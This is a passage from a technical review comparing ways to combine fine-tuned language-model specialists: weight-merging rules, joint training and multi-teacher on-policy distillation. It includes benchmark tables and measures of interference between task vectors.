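The newer rules have a large advantage when each specialist has a distinct task. Zhang and colleagues merged fully fine-tuned copies of a small CLIP model and measured the following average accuracies.

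| Rule | 8 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 66.3% | 61.0% |
| Scaled addition | 70.8% | 60.5% |
| TIES | 75.1% | 63.4% |
| TSV-M | 85.9% | 77.1% |
| DC-Merge | 87.1% | 80.6% |
| Separate specialists | 92.8% | 91.4% |

The advantage was smaller on a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Scaled addition scored 53.9%, TIES 53.1% and DC-Merge 59.6%, compared with 63.6% for joint training.

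### Rankings on public language models

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, obtained nearly the opposite ranking. For each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they collected twelve fine-tuned checkpoints published by others. They merged random subsets and measured average accuracy on sixteen benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The checkpoints had no common purpose. For example, the pool for the smallest Llama model included one tuned for safety and another that was "abliterated", or edited to stop it refusing requests.

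The table shows the share of merges that beat the original model and the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is based on a single merge per model.

| Rule | 2 checkpoints | 6 checkpoints | 12 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Task Arithmetic" | 49%, −0.02 | 100%, +0.74 | 100%, +1.02 |
| TIES | 78%, +0.11 | 87%, +0.18 | 75%, +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 53%, +0.02 | 82%, +0.09 | 100%, +0.13 |
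| TSV-M | 22%, −1.41 | 8%, −2.04 | 0%, −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 12%, −1.97 | 0%, −5.36 |

Model Stock averages the checkpoints, then moves the result back towards the original model. The less the checkpoints' task vectors agree in direction, the further back it moves. These vectors were nearly orthogonal, so the merged model hardly differed from the original. Hitit and colleagues also tried raising the weaker singular values of a merged update. With Task Arithmetic, this lowered the score by 4.52 points when merging two checkpoints and raised it by 1.07 points when merging twelve.

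The winning rule was actually averaging, because the software divided the sum of the vectors by the number of vectors. This is why the rule's label in the table is in quotation marks. When Hitit and colleagues turned off the division, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

Averaging suits this test because the original models were already good and only a quarter of the individual checkpoints improved on them. At every size, the original model beat TSV-M and Iso-C merges on average. Staying close to the original is less useful to a developer who merges in a safety component to change the model's behaviour. An average of twelve checkpoints keeps only a twelfth of each one's update, and the benchmarks didn't measure the effect on refusals.

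Scale may also explain part of the spectral rules' failure. TSV-M and Iso-C moved the weights several times as far as the other rules, and Hitit and colleagues link this distance to the lost accuracy. Replacing singular values with their mean can never lengthen an update, so Iso-C must have started from an update longer than the average of the task vectors, probably their sum. The study varied λ for Task Arithmetic and TIES but not for TSV-M or Iso-C, so a smaller λ might have improved their accuracy.

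Hitit and colleagues' results support averaging as a way to improve slightly on the original model, but they don't establish that it beats the best single checkpoint, as the study suggests it does. With four checkpoints, 80% of averages on the smaller Llama model and all of those on the two Qwen models scored above the checkpoint listed as the best. On the larger Llama model, none did. But the same table shows between 17% and 75% of the individual checkpoints scoring above this "best" one, which is impossible if it really is the best. For both Qwen models, the listed score is below the original model's, although several checkpoints beat the original.

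The same researchers found little interference when the domains were clearly separated. For each Qwen model, they merged three medical and three mathematical checkpoints together, and the merged model was about as good in each domain as a merge of only that domain's three checkpoints. Iso-C was less stable on the smaller model.

### Rankings that change with the pair

Even for a fixed pair of skills, no rule is reliably best. Liu and colleagues merged specialists based on Llama 2, with these results.

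| Merge | Skill tested | Specialist | Averaging | Scaled addition | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and mathematics, 7B | Instructions | 31.7% | 32.9% | 35.1% | 39.9% |
| | Mathematics | 55.6% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 45.9% |
| Mathematics and code, 7B | Mathematics | 55.6% | 45.9% | 51.3% | 4.3% |
| | Code | 20.8% | 13.8% | 15.0% | 22.4% |
| Instructions and mathematics, 13B | Instructions | 77.5% | 75.6% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
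| | Mathematics | 58.5% | 63.1% | 61.0% | 27.6% |
| Mathematics and code, 13B | Mathematics | 58.5% | 50.5% | 58.9% | 60.0% |
| | Code | 28.0% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 15.6% |

TIES removed almost all of the merged model's mathematics ability in one merge with code but gave the best mathematics score in the other. A developer who tested only code or instruction following would have chosen TIES every time.

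Liu and colleagues also examined entries with opposite signs, after expressing both updates in shared directions. In the smaller merge of instructions and mathematics, instruction following scored 30.3% with these entries removed. Restoring them at slightly more than full strength raised it to 39.1%, while mathematics fell from 52.2% to 50.0%. The entries that a sign election would delete can therefore account for much of a component's behaviour. But they can also cause the damage TIES is meant to prevent, as when adding the coding model's opposite-sign entries to the mathematics model reduced its mathematics score to zero.

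### Larger models and more components

The choice of rule seems to matter less for large models. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight specialist versions of Google's PaLM-2 using averaging, scaled addition, TIES, and a combination of DARE and TIES. The four rules gave very similar results at 64 billion parameters. Merging also worked better when the specialists started from an instruction-tuned model than from one that was only pretrained.

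*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found the same convergence across 10,866 merges of Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Neither study tested spectral rules.

Wang and colleagues also explain why averaging more specialists helps. Suppose the task vectors have mean μ and covariance C, and the merge adds c times the average of k of them. If g is the gradient of the loss at the starting weights and H its curvature, the expected loss is approximately

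L(θ₀) + c·gᵀμ + ½c²·μᵀHμ + (c²/2k)·Tr(HC)

Only the last term depends on k. It measures the harm from changes unique to each specialist, which partly cancel when averaged. Averaging two specialists removes half of this term and averaging five removes 80%, which fits the observation that gains flatten after about five or six specialists.

The formula describes the average over random choices of specialists, and the loss was measured on predicting text in mathematics, science and code. The formula therefore doesn't imply that a particular safety component keeps its effect when a developer adds a sixth component to the merge.

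### Predicting which pairs merge well

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, tried to predict accuracy before merging. They fine-tuned two CLIP models on each of twenty image tasks and computed 28 similarity measures for each of the 190 pairs per model. A weighted sum of these measures predicted merged accuracy on pairs involving an unseen task with a correlation of 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the model and merging rule, which accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation.

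A large distance between the two specialists' loss gradients was the most consistent warning sign of a poor merge, and estimating it takes only ten examples per task. Leaving out the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15. Which other measures were useful depended on the merging rule. Scaled addition and TIES did better when the task vectors were close, while averaging, DARE and TSV-M depended more on shared input directions.

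These predictions could help a developer decide which pairs to test first, but they are too weak to replace the tests. They also come from image classifiers. When Lu and Jiang trained language models on several rewards, gradients were almost no help in predicting which objectives would get worse.

### Setting the scale

Tuning λ can matter more than removing conflicts. In the TIES experiments on T5-base, leaving out the sign election lowered the score by 1.4 points, and fixing λ at 1 lowered it by 2.5. For small adapters, the drops were 1.1 and 5.2 points.

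Default values transfer poorly. Without validation data, scaled addition at the recommended λ of 0.4 scored 60.4% on the eight image tasks, almost ten points below its tuned score and worse than plain averaging. TIES originally defaulted to λ = 1 with the largest 20% of entries, but Hitit and colleagues settled on λ = 0.1 with the largest 10%. The effect of λ also depends on whether the software divides by the number of vectors. If it does, λ = 10 in a merge of twelve gives each vector 83% of its full strength. Hitit and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed between λ = 0.1 and 1.9 but dropped markedly at λ = 10.

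A single λ can't correct a badly balanced merge because it scales every component by the same factor. Separate coefficients can, but the number of possible merges grows quickly. With ten settings per coefficient, two components give 100 merges and six give a million. Evaluating the merges takes most of the compute, rather than producing them. Crisostomi describes MERGE³, an evolutionary search that reduces the compute needed for evaluation by up to 50 times by estimating performance from a small selection of test questions.

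The validation data should cover every component, with a minimum score for each, because an average can hide a large loss on one of them. In the 13-billion-parameter merge of mathematics and code above, TIES had the highest average of the three rules, but its code score was little more than half the specialist's. The more combinations a developer tries, the more the best score reflects luck, so the final measurement needs questions that were not used in the search.

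## Deciding between joint training, merging and distillation

Even a well-tuned merge may be worse than a single model trained on all the objectives from the start. A developer can also distil finished specialist models into a new model instead of merging them. Several studies compare these methods on the same tasks, but most test skills such as mathematics and coding rather than values.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

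Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared joint training with merging on three values in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and used ten preference datasets. For joint training, they tried three ways of mixing the datasets. For merging, they sorted the datasets into five groups (one for each value and two that combined helpfulness with another value), trained a specialist model on each group and merged the five models. They trained every model with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

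The table shows three of the merges and the best mixture, which filtered out conflicting examples. Yang and colleagues designed the RESM rule, which extends TSV-M by reweighting the specialists' updates and choosing a different rank for each layer. OR-Bench tests whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. The last column averages the percentage improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where harmlessness is the average of the safety and OR-Bench scores.

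| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | OR-Bench | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | |
| Best mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Averaging | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| TSV-M | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |
| Mistral, before training | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | |
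| Best mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
| Averaging | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 0.0% |
| TSV-M | 43.0 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 78.5 | 2.5% |
| RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.4% |

On Llama, the OR-Bench score rose from 27 to 69, which accounts for about 12 of the 15 points RESM gained. The safety score fell slightly. The merge therefore helped mainly by reducing needless refusals, and one specialist could do much of that alone. The model trained only on the data that combined helpfulness with harmlessness gained 9.7%, almost as much as the best mixture.

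Mistral already answered three quarters of the OR-Bench requests, so it had less to gain. Averaging gained almost nothing, and two other simple merges ended slightly below the starting model. Every mixture and merge also lowered honesty, although the honesty specialist alone had raised it to 65.2. The mixtures lost at most 0.2 points and the merges lost between 0.4 and 6.1, so a developer who cared most about honesty would have done better to mix the data than to merge models.

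Merging also had more chances to win, because the comparison tested twelve existing rules against three mixtures. By the published figures, only three of the twelve beat the best mixture on each model. The paper lists that mixture's average on Llama as 73.2, but its safety and OR-Bench scores average 71.1, so its gain should probably be 9.0%, which six rules beat. With either figure, a developer who picks a merge rule in advance can't count on beating a good mixture.

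Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. On Mistral, harmlessness training lowered honesty by 3.2 points. But honesty training made the model more cautious, raising its safety score from 78.1 to 84.0 and lowering its OR-Bench score from 74.7 to 60.8. This added caution lowered the harmlessness average.

### Five skills, trained together or apart

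*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) adds reinforcement learning and distillation to the comparison. The experiments start from Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on 14 million examples. Separate specialists in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and the use of software tools then trained for 400 steps each. Another model trained on all five datasets at once for 1,000 steps. Each of its responses received only the reward for its own domain, so the domains could conflict through the shared weights but not over the reward for a single response.

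The table gives the average of nine tests, with selected results. The row for specialists uses each specialist's score in its own domain.

| Route | Average | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | Science (GPQA) | Instructions (IFBench) | Tools (BFCL) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.0 | 56.0 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.4 | 50.1 | |
| Five specialists | 60.2 | 77.7 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 59.5 | 59.1 | 15,779 |
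| Averaging | 53.7 | 67.6 | 58.9 | 50.1 | 40.8 | 53.2 | 15,779 |
| TIES | 61.0 | 81.2 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 54.8 | 61.7 | 15,779 |
| On-policy distillation | 61.6 | 80.6 | 63.3 | 55.2 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 17,230 |
| Mixed training | 61.2 | 81.2 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 10,051 |

TIES, distillation and mixed training scored too close together to rank, especially as several of the tests used only one answer per question. Mixed training reached this level with 58% of the GPU hours needed to train the specialists and then distill them. When each specialist stopped after 200 steps, so that merging and mixed training both used 1,000 training steps in total, the merged model averaged only 57.0.

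Joint training, merging and distillation all did slightly better on average than the specialists, because the domains helped one another. Training on mathematics alone raised the science score from 42.7 to 58.5, more than training on science did. Training on instructions alone raised the AIME score from 56.0 to 67.8. Training on any other single domain did not improve tool use, but merging the coding specialist into the tool specialist raised the tool-use score from 59.1 to 62.3. The specialists had changed many of the same weights in mildly similar directions, which may be why they interfered so little.

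Coding was an exception, as merging the mathematics specialist into the coding specialist with TIES lowered the LiveCodeBench v5 score from 65.0 to 60.4. Some losses within a domain also don't show up in the averages. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the mixed model was more accurate than the mathematics specialist on twelve and less accurate on nine. The largest gain was 50 percentage points and the largest loss was 23.

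Mixed training also lowered the model's score on judging its own reasoning, which the nine tests did not measure. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether it was good enough to support a correct answer. The starting model scored 83.3, the weight merge 82.3, the distilled model 81.0 and the mixed model 58.1. Part of the drop may be due to format, since a reply without a readable verdict counted as a rejection. Still, a developer who wants the model to check its own work should test this before choosing mixed training.

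### Distilling several teachers into one student

*Multi-teacher on-policy distillation* keeps the specialists as teachers and trains a new student, which usually starts from the same model they did. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one training step as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt from one of the domains.
2. The training software sends the response to the teacher for that domain.
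3. The teacher reads the response and computes how likely it would have been to write each possible token at each position. This is much quicker than writing a response.
4. The student's weights change so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

If π is the student and π_d the teacher for domain d, the loss at each position is the KL divergence from student to teacher:

loss = Σ π(v) · log [π(v)/π_d(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

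Training averages this loss over the positions in each response. Suppose only two next tokens are possible at some position, and the student gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The loss at that position is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31, and it would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities.

A version that needs less compute uses only the token the student wrote and treats log π_d − log π as a reward. In the example, the reward is +0.41 for the first token and −1.39 for the second. Scoring each token provides far more information than ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives a single score to a response that may be thousands of tokens long.

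On-policy distillation also trains the student on its own responses, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes. In *offline distillation*, the student imitates responses that the teachers wrote, so it gets no training on what to do after an error that a teacher wouldn't make.

Sending each prompt to one teacher avoids conflicts between teachers. This works better for mathematics and coding than for the household chemicals question, which concerns both helpfulness and harmlessness. For such a question, a developer could have both teachers score the response, with weights that sum to one. The combined loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the weighted product that multi-objective decoding computes, so one model can replace several. If the loss treats each position separately, the student also has that method's token-by-token error.

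The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes distilling Beam's agentic and alignment experts into a student by drawing a teacher separately for each response, based on the type of task. If both experts cover a type of task, the student learns a compromise between them. If only the agentic expert covers it, the student gets no training signal from the alignment expert on those tasks.

When a dataset has no domain labels to route by, *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) weights the teachers at every token according to how much their preferences for the next token have shifted. On mixed data for mathematics, code and instructions, the student closed 91.5% of the gap to correctly routed teachers, compared with 54.4% for the best earlier method without labels.

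### Distillation against the other routes

Ma and colleagues compared six ways of combining three specialists based on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column shows the average score across domains, after rescaling each domain's scores so that the starting model scores 0 and that domain's specialist scores 1. Sequential training means reinforcement learning on one domain after another.

| Route | Mathematics (AIME 2025 and 2026) | Instructions (IFBench) | Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | Rescaled average |
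|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialists | 59.2 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Averaging | 53.7 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 0.33 |
| Scaled addition | 56.7 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 0.86 |
| Sequential training | 55.2 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 0.78 |
| Mixed training | 58.2 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 0.88 |
| Offline distillation | 57.5 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 0.82 |
| On-policy distillation | 58.4 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 0.94 |

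On-policy distillation ranked first, but it beat mixed training by only 0.2 points in mathematics and 1.6 points in software engineering. The software engineering gap is eight of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which each model attempted once. These small gaps and the near tie in *To Mix or To Merge* suggest that the two routes produce models of similar quality when the specialists are close to the student.

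The student reached its teachers' level after about 25,000 responses on instructions and 30,000 on software engineering, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to come close. But each teacher had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 responses, so distillation saves computation only if the developer already has the teachers or wants them for another reason.

Offline distillation did worst in software engineering, where an early mistake can affect every later step. But *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned offline methods recovered the specialists' abilities about as well as on-policy distillation. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the offline version averaged 60.5, about one point lower than the on-policy version.

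Large developers have nevertheless favoured on-policy distillation. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) presents it as an alternative to both merging weights and training on a fixed set of expert responses. According to Ma and colleagues, the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks and trailed them by 0.8 points on software engineering and 2.2 on instruction following. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and instruction following, each with fine-tuning and then GRPO, before distilling them into one model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek compared probabilities over the full vocabulary to make the training signal more faithful. *MOPD-Router* (2026) also lists GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models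 trained with the method.

Part of distillation's appeal is organizational. Ma and colleagues point out that if one teacher's training run fails, only that team has to restart, whereas a failure in mixed training forces every domain to restart. Distillation can also be repeated. When they trained new mathematics and instruction teachers from the distilled student and distilled again, the rescaled average rose from 0.94 to 0.99.

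### Teachers that have drifted away

Distillation becomes much harder when the teacher's token probabilities are far from the student's. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger and stronger model that wasn't trained from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The initial KL divergence per token was 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. After distillation from the new teacher, the student scored 51.6% on AIME 2026, compared with 65.3% using the specialist and 54.5% before distillation. With a version of the loss that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the score fell to under 1%.

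Specialists can drift even when they share a starting point. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in specialists that had been through heavy fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. The measure was how many of the student's 32 most likely next tokens were also among the teacher's 32 most likely. This overlap ranged from 69% to 86% for six specialists at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, and was below 70% for three of five public specialists based on Qwen3-4B. The table shows how much of the specialists' average improvement each route recovered.

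| Route | Kuaishou, six specialists | Public, five specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| TIES | 42.3% | not reported |
| Offline distillation | 24.2% | 51.8% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| *No Pain, More Gain* | 79.8% | 94.1% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 97.0% | 97.5% |

The difference between 97.0% and 79.8% in the Kuaishou results is only 0.6 points, because the specialists were only 3.6 points better than the student on average. The merging results also need some caution, because scaled addition beat averaging by 0.46 or 0.47 points on all six abilities, which is strangely regular for separate tests. The public results are more convincing because the specialists there had improved by 27 points. Even so, plain distillation lowered the medical score from 69.5 to 67.2, while the specialist scored 80.7.

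Liang and colleagues made four main changes to plain distillation and removed them one at a time in the Kuaishou experiment to see which mattered. The method recovered 91.3% of the improvement before a final refinement stage.

The largest drop, 30.6 percentage points, came from averaging the loss over all tokens instead of weighting each teacher equally. Reasoning responses averaged 5,500 tokens and image-perception responses 1,100, so with equal numbers of prompts the reasoning teacher has five times as much influence. *Open-MOPD* (2026) identifies the same problem. Extra influence doesn't guarantee improvement either, since agentic tasks received the largest share of the training signal and still ended below their starting score.

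Removing a "self teacher" caused a drop almost as large, 30.5 points. The self teacher is a frozen copy of the student from the start of distillation, and it supervises prompts that the original student could already answer. It limits drift much as a KL penalty does. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a similar frozen copy in MiMo-V2.5, which also adds a reward for correct outcomes so that the student isn't limited to its teachers' ability.

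Distillation that started from the original student scored 19.9 points lower than distillation that started from an average of the student and all the specialists. The average performs poorly without further training, but its overlap with the teachers is 2.5 to 6.5 points higher than the original student's, so it can learn from them more easily. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that merging image-and-text specialists closed 67% of the gap to the teachers before any distillation. Merging and distillation can therefore be two stages of one procedure.

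Performance fell by 13.9 points when random prompts replaced prompts that the specialist could solve and the student couldn't. The random prompts also produced a lower distillation loss and a higher overlap, so a developer who looked only at those two metrics would have chosen the worse model.

### Beyond the training prompts

A student can nearly match its teachers on familiar tests and still lose abilities elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B and distilled each one back into a fresh copy. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on easier mathematics tests, but scored 10.8% below the original model on harder competition problems. When several teachers taught one student, the loss on the harder problems was 11.2 points, compared with 15.7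 points for mixed training on the same data.

The way Wang and colleagues grouped the tests exaggerates this. They counted a test as familiar only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so any test on which a specialist had clearly become worse counted as unfamiliar. Another experiment is less open to this objection because its teacher, the larger Qwen3-32B, was generally better than the student. The student still lost 3.7% on the harder problems when its prompts came from narrow datasets. When a tenth of the prompts came from a broader mathematics collection, the student improved on the original model in all five tests.

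Replaying other material also helped. Wang and colleagues used a specialist as the teacher for grade-school mathematics and the original model as the teacher for some coding prompts. The replay raised the AIME 2025 score from 60.8% to 67.5% and lowered the grade-school mathematics score by only 0.2 points.

Tasks that need two skills at once are harder to improve. One student was distilled from a coding teacher and a long-document teacher, and it improved at both skills. On coding questions about long documents, however, it still scored 44%, the same as before distillation, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. Mixed training reached 46%. Across three such pairs of skills, distillation did slightly better than mixed training on the combined tasks but remained 24% below the best teacher.

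Mixed training has a potential advantage here because it rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to a teacher. In a small arithmetic experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models on two operations separately and tested them on combinations. The distilled students levelled off at 80 to 90% accuracy, and mixed training eventually overtook them. The network had only three layers and the combinations were easy to learn, so it is unclear whether this would happen in a large language model.

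Distillation could leave the same gap between a value and a skill as separately trained adapters could. For a student to learn how to respond to harmful programming tasks, the training prompts have to include such tasks, and the safety teacher has to score at least some of them.

### Choosing a route

Access to data may determine which method to use. Joint training needs every team's prompts and reward functions in one place. Distillation needs suitable prompts and the teachers' token probabilities, but no reward functions. Merging needs only the weights and enough test examples to choose the coefficients. A developer who downloads two public specialists without their training data can therefore merge them immediately, or distil them using new prompts.

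If the data are available, the compute needed depends on which models have already been trained. In *To Mix or To Merge*, mixed training took about 10,000 GPU hours and distillation about 1,450. Training on everything together would save a great deal of compute for a team starting from nothing, while distillation would save even more for a team that already had the five specialists. Keeping separate specialists also reduces the compute needed for later updates. Retraining the science specialist and distilling again would take about 2,600 hours, roughly a quarter of a new mixed run. The same update for coding, the specialist that takes the most compute to train, would take about 7,900 hours, so the saving is much smaller.

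Testing each specialist beforehand at the strength it will have in the merge can help show whether merging will preserve its improvement. Averaging six specialists with their starting model, for example, keeps one seventh of each specialist's change in weights. Liang and colleagues found that the business specialist's improvement appeared mostly at low strengths, whereas general reasoning gained little or got worse until the weights were close to the specialist's. Averaging therefore recovered 74% of the improvement in business understanding but made reasoning worse than before. If a specialist's improvement appears only near full strength, distillation is the safer choice.

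Before distilling, the developer can measure the overlap between student and teacher on a few hundred of the student's own responses. If the overlap is high, plain distillation will probably work. If it is low, the developer should try starting from an average and check that the overlap rises, because it fell slightly for one of the public specialists, in finance. Liang and colleagues used an 80% threshold to decide which teachers to bring back during refinement, but they didn't tune it, so it is only a rough guide. For a teacher with a different starting model, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that transfers only the change in the teacher's logits during the teacher's own training.

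Skills that help one another, like mathematics and science, are good candidates for mixed training. Values that apply to the same response need more care, because someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. In merging, this trade-off depends on the coefficients, whose effects are hard to predict. In routing, it depends on which teacher receives the prompt. Joint training makes the trade-off explicit through a weighted reward or a limit on harm. The covariance between the rewards can then give an early but unreliable warning that performance on one objective will fall.

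Joint training and distillation both fix the balance in the finished model. A developer who expects to change it often should keep the specialists and either merge them again with new coefficients or combine their probabilities during decoding. Once the balance is stable, distilling the combined probabilities into one student would remove the need to run every specialist.

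## Testing a combination for hidden conflicts

A merged model can pass its benchmarks even though one component has weakened another on prompts that the benchmarks don't cover. Testing every behaviour takes a lot of time and compute, so researchers have looked for signs of conflict that are easier to measure. Some tests compare the components' weights without running a model. Others compare the merged model's outputs or activations with those of its parts.

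### Comparing the weights

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between two task vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. The *sign conflict rate* is the share of weights that the two vectors push in opposite directions, usually ignoring weights that either vector barely changes. *Subspace overlap* applies to low-rank updates. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are the r output directions that each update uses, the overlap is

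‖U₁ᵀU₂‖ / √r

which is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they share nothing.

The two vectors used earlier to compare merging rules, (0.9, −0.1, 0.5) and (−0.3, 0.02, 0.7), have a cosine of 0.10. They conflict on the first weight and agree strongly on the third, and these two effects nearly cancel in the cosine. A cosine near zero can therefore mean that two components change different weights, or that they agree on some weights and conflict on others.

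A developer should also expect a cosine near zero between adapters by default. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained one rank-8 adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from biology to law. Across all 11,175 pairs, the mean cosine was 0.0066, and every pair fell between 0.004 and 0.013. Adapters for closely related articles were almost as orthogonal as adapters for unrelated ones.

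The cause is that each LoRA adapter starts training with its own random matrix A, which determines the r input directions that the update can respond to. If A stays close to its starting value, two adapters' updates will have a cosine similarity of only about r/k, even if they receive identical gradients, where k is the number of inputs to the layer. With r = 8 and k = 4,096, that is 0.002. The observed mean was nearly four times the average of r/k over all layers, so the adapters had moved slightly towards shared directions. Subspace overlap was also above chance, at 0.155 compared with 0.051, but the similarity of the articles explained only 1.5% of its variation.

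The weights contained some information about content. On average, 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbours came from the same subject area, compared with 16% by chance. But this didn't clearly help in choosing a useful adapter. For 30 articles, Pulici and colleagues withheld the article's own adapter, applied the nearest remaining one and tested it on sentences with a missing fact. The nearest adapter scored 0.435, compared with 0.415 for a random adapter and 0.507 for the article's own. With so few articles, a sizeable benefit from choosing the nearest adapter remains possible.

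Even adapters that learn the same task can be nearly orthogonal. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) analyse adapters trained on different versions of the image model CLIP. If each version arranges its internal units independently, the typical cosine between their adapters in a 12-layer model is at most about 0.007. They also warn that orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee that an added update has little effect on predictions. In the earlier one-layer example, the safety and helpfulness updates were exactly orthogonal but acted on the same requests.

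Two experiments tested whether merging rules that account for direction work better. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for an image generator on 30 concepts and merged them in pairs. In each layer, they randomly assigned every output coordinate to at most one adapter, so the two contributions could not overlap. But participants preferred images from plain addition in 81.3% of comparisons.

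Random assignment also discards half of each adapter's output, which could lower image quality by itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues dropped half of each output without preventing overlap. Participants preferred plain addition to this control 84.0% of the time, but preferred the orthogonal version to the control only 52.7% of the time. The loss of quality therefore came mainly from dropping outputs, and preventing overlap made almost no difference.

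The other experiment is less informative. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) compared plain averaging with a rule that averages the directions of the updates separately from their sizes. Cosine similarity indicated when the two rules would behave alike but not how well the merged adapters would perform. When two subject areas were merged on Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered 0.53% of questions correctly under both rules on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Scores this low leave little room to detect interference. When two updates have equal norms, both rules also produce the same direction and differ only in length, so the comparison hardly tests whether overlapping directions cause harm.

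A very high cosine or a large difference in norms is still worth investigating, because it can reveal a duplicated update or one component that dominates the rest, but a low cosine is not evidence that a merge is safe.

### Comparing the merged model with an additive prediction

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measure non-additivity in the model's outputs. They add one task vector at strength α and another at strength β, with each strength running from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. This gives a grid of 49 models, of which 36 contain both vectors. For each of the 36, they predict the logits from the models that contain only one vector:

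predicted logits = logits(α, 0) + logits(0, β) − logits(0, 0)

The first two terms both include the starting model's logits, so the formula subtracts them once. The prediction uses each vector's measured effect at the same strength, so it already accounts for any leveling off in that effect as strength increases. Only a departure from the prediction that appears when both vectors are present counts as an interaction.

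The predicted probability is the product of the two single-vector models' probabilities, divided by the starting model's probability. Decoding uses the same formula, one token at a time, to combine two policies into one for the sum of their rewards.

Zhu and colleagues then measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities of the next token. This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero if they are identical and never exceeds 0.69. Dividing by the total change from the starting model gives the *interaction ratio*:

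ratio = average divergence(merged, predicted) / average divergence(merged, starting model)

The numerator and denominator are averaged separately over the prompts and the 36 models before dividing, so a prompt on which the model hardly changes can't dominate the result.

Suppose the next token begins either a refusal or an answer, and the starting model gives each a probability of 50%. The safety vector alone raises the refusal logit by 2, giving refusal a probability of 88%, and the helpfulness vector alone lowers the logit by 1, giving 27%. The additive prediction is that the logit rises by 1, giving 73%. If the merged model gives refusal a probability of 68%, its divergence is 0.0016 from the prediction and 0.0169 from the starting model, so the ratio is about 9%.

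Zhu and colleagues trained adapters on mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses, using three random seeds for each. They rescaled the task vectors to a common norm because a small vector keeps the model close to its starting point and so may look more additive. They obtained these ratios on code prompts with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Vectors added | Interaction ratio |
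|---|---|
| Code and a random direction | 0.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 2.5% |
| Code and safety | 8.5% |
| Code and code, from different seeds | 9.3% |

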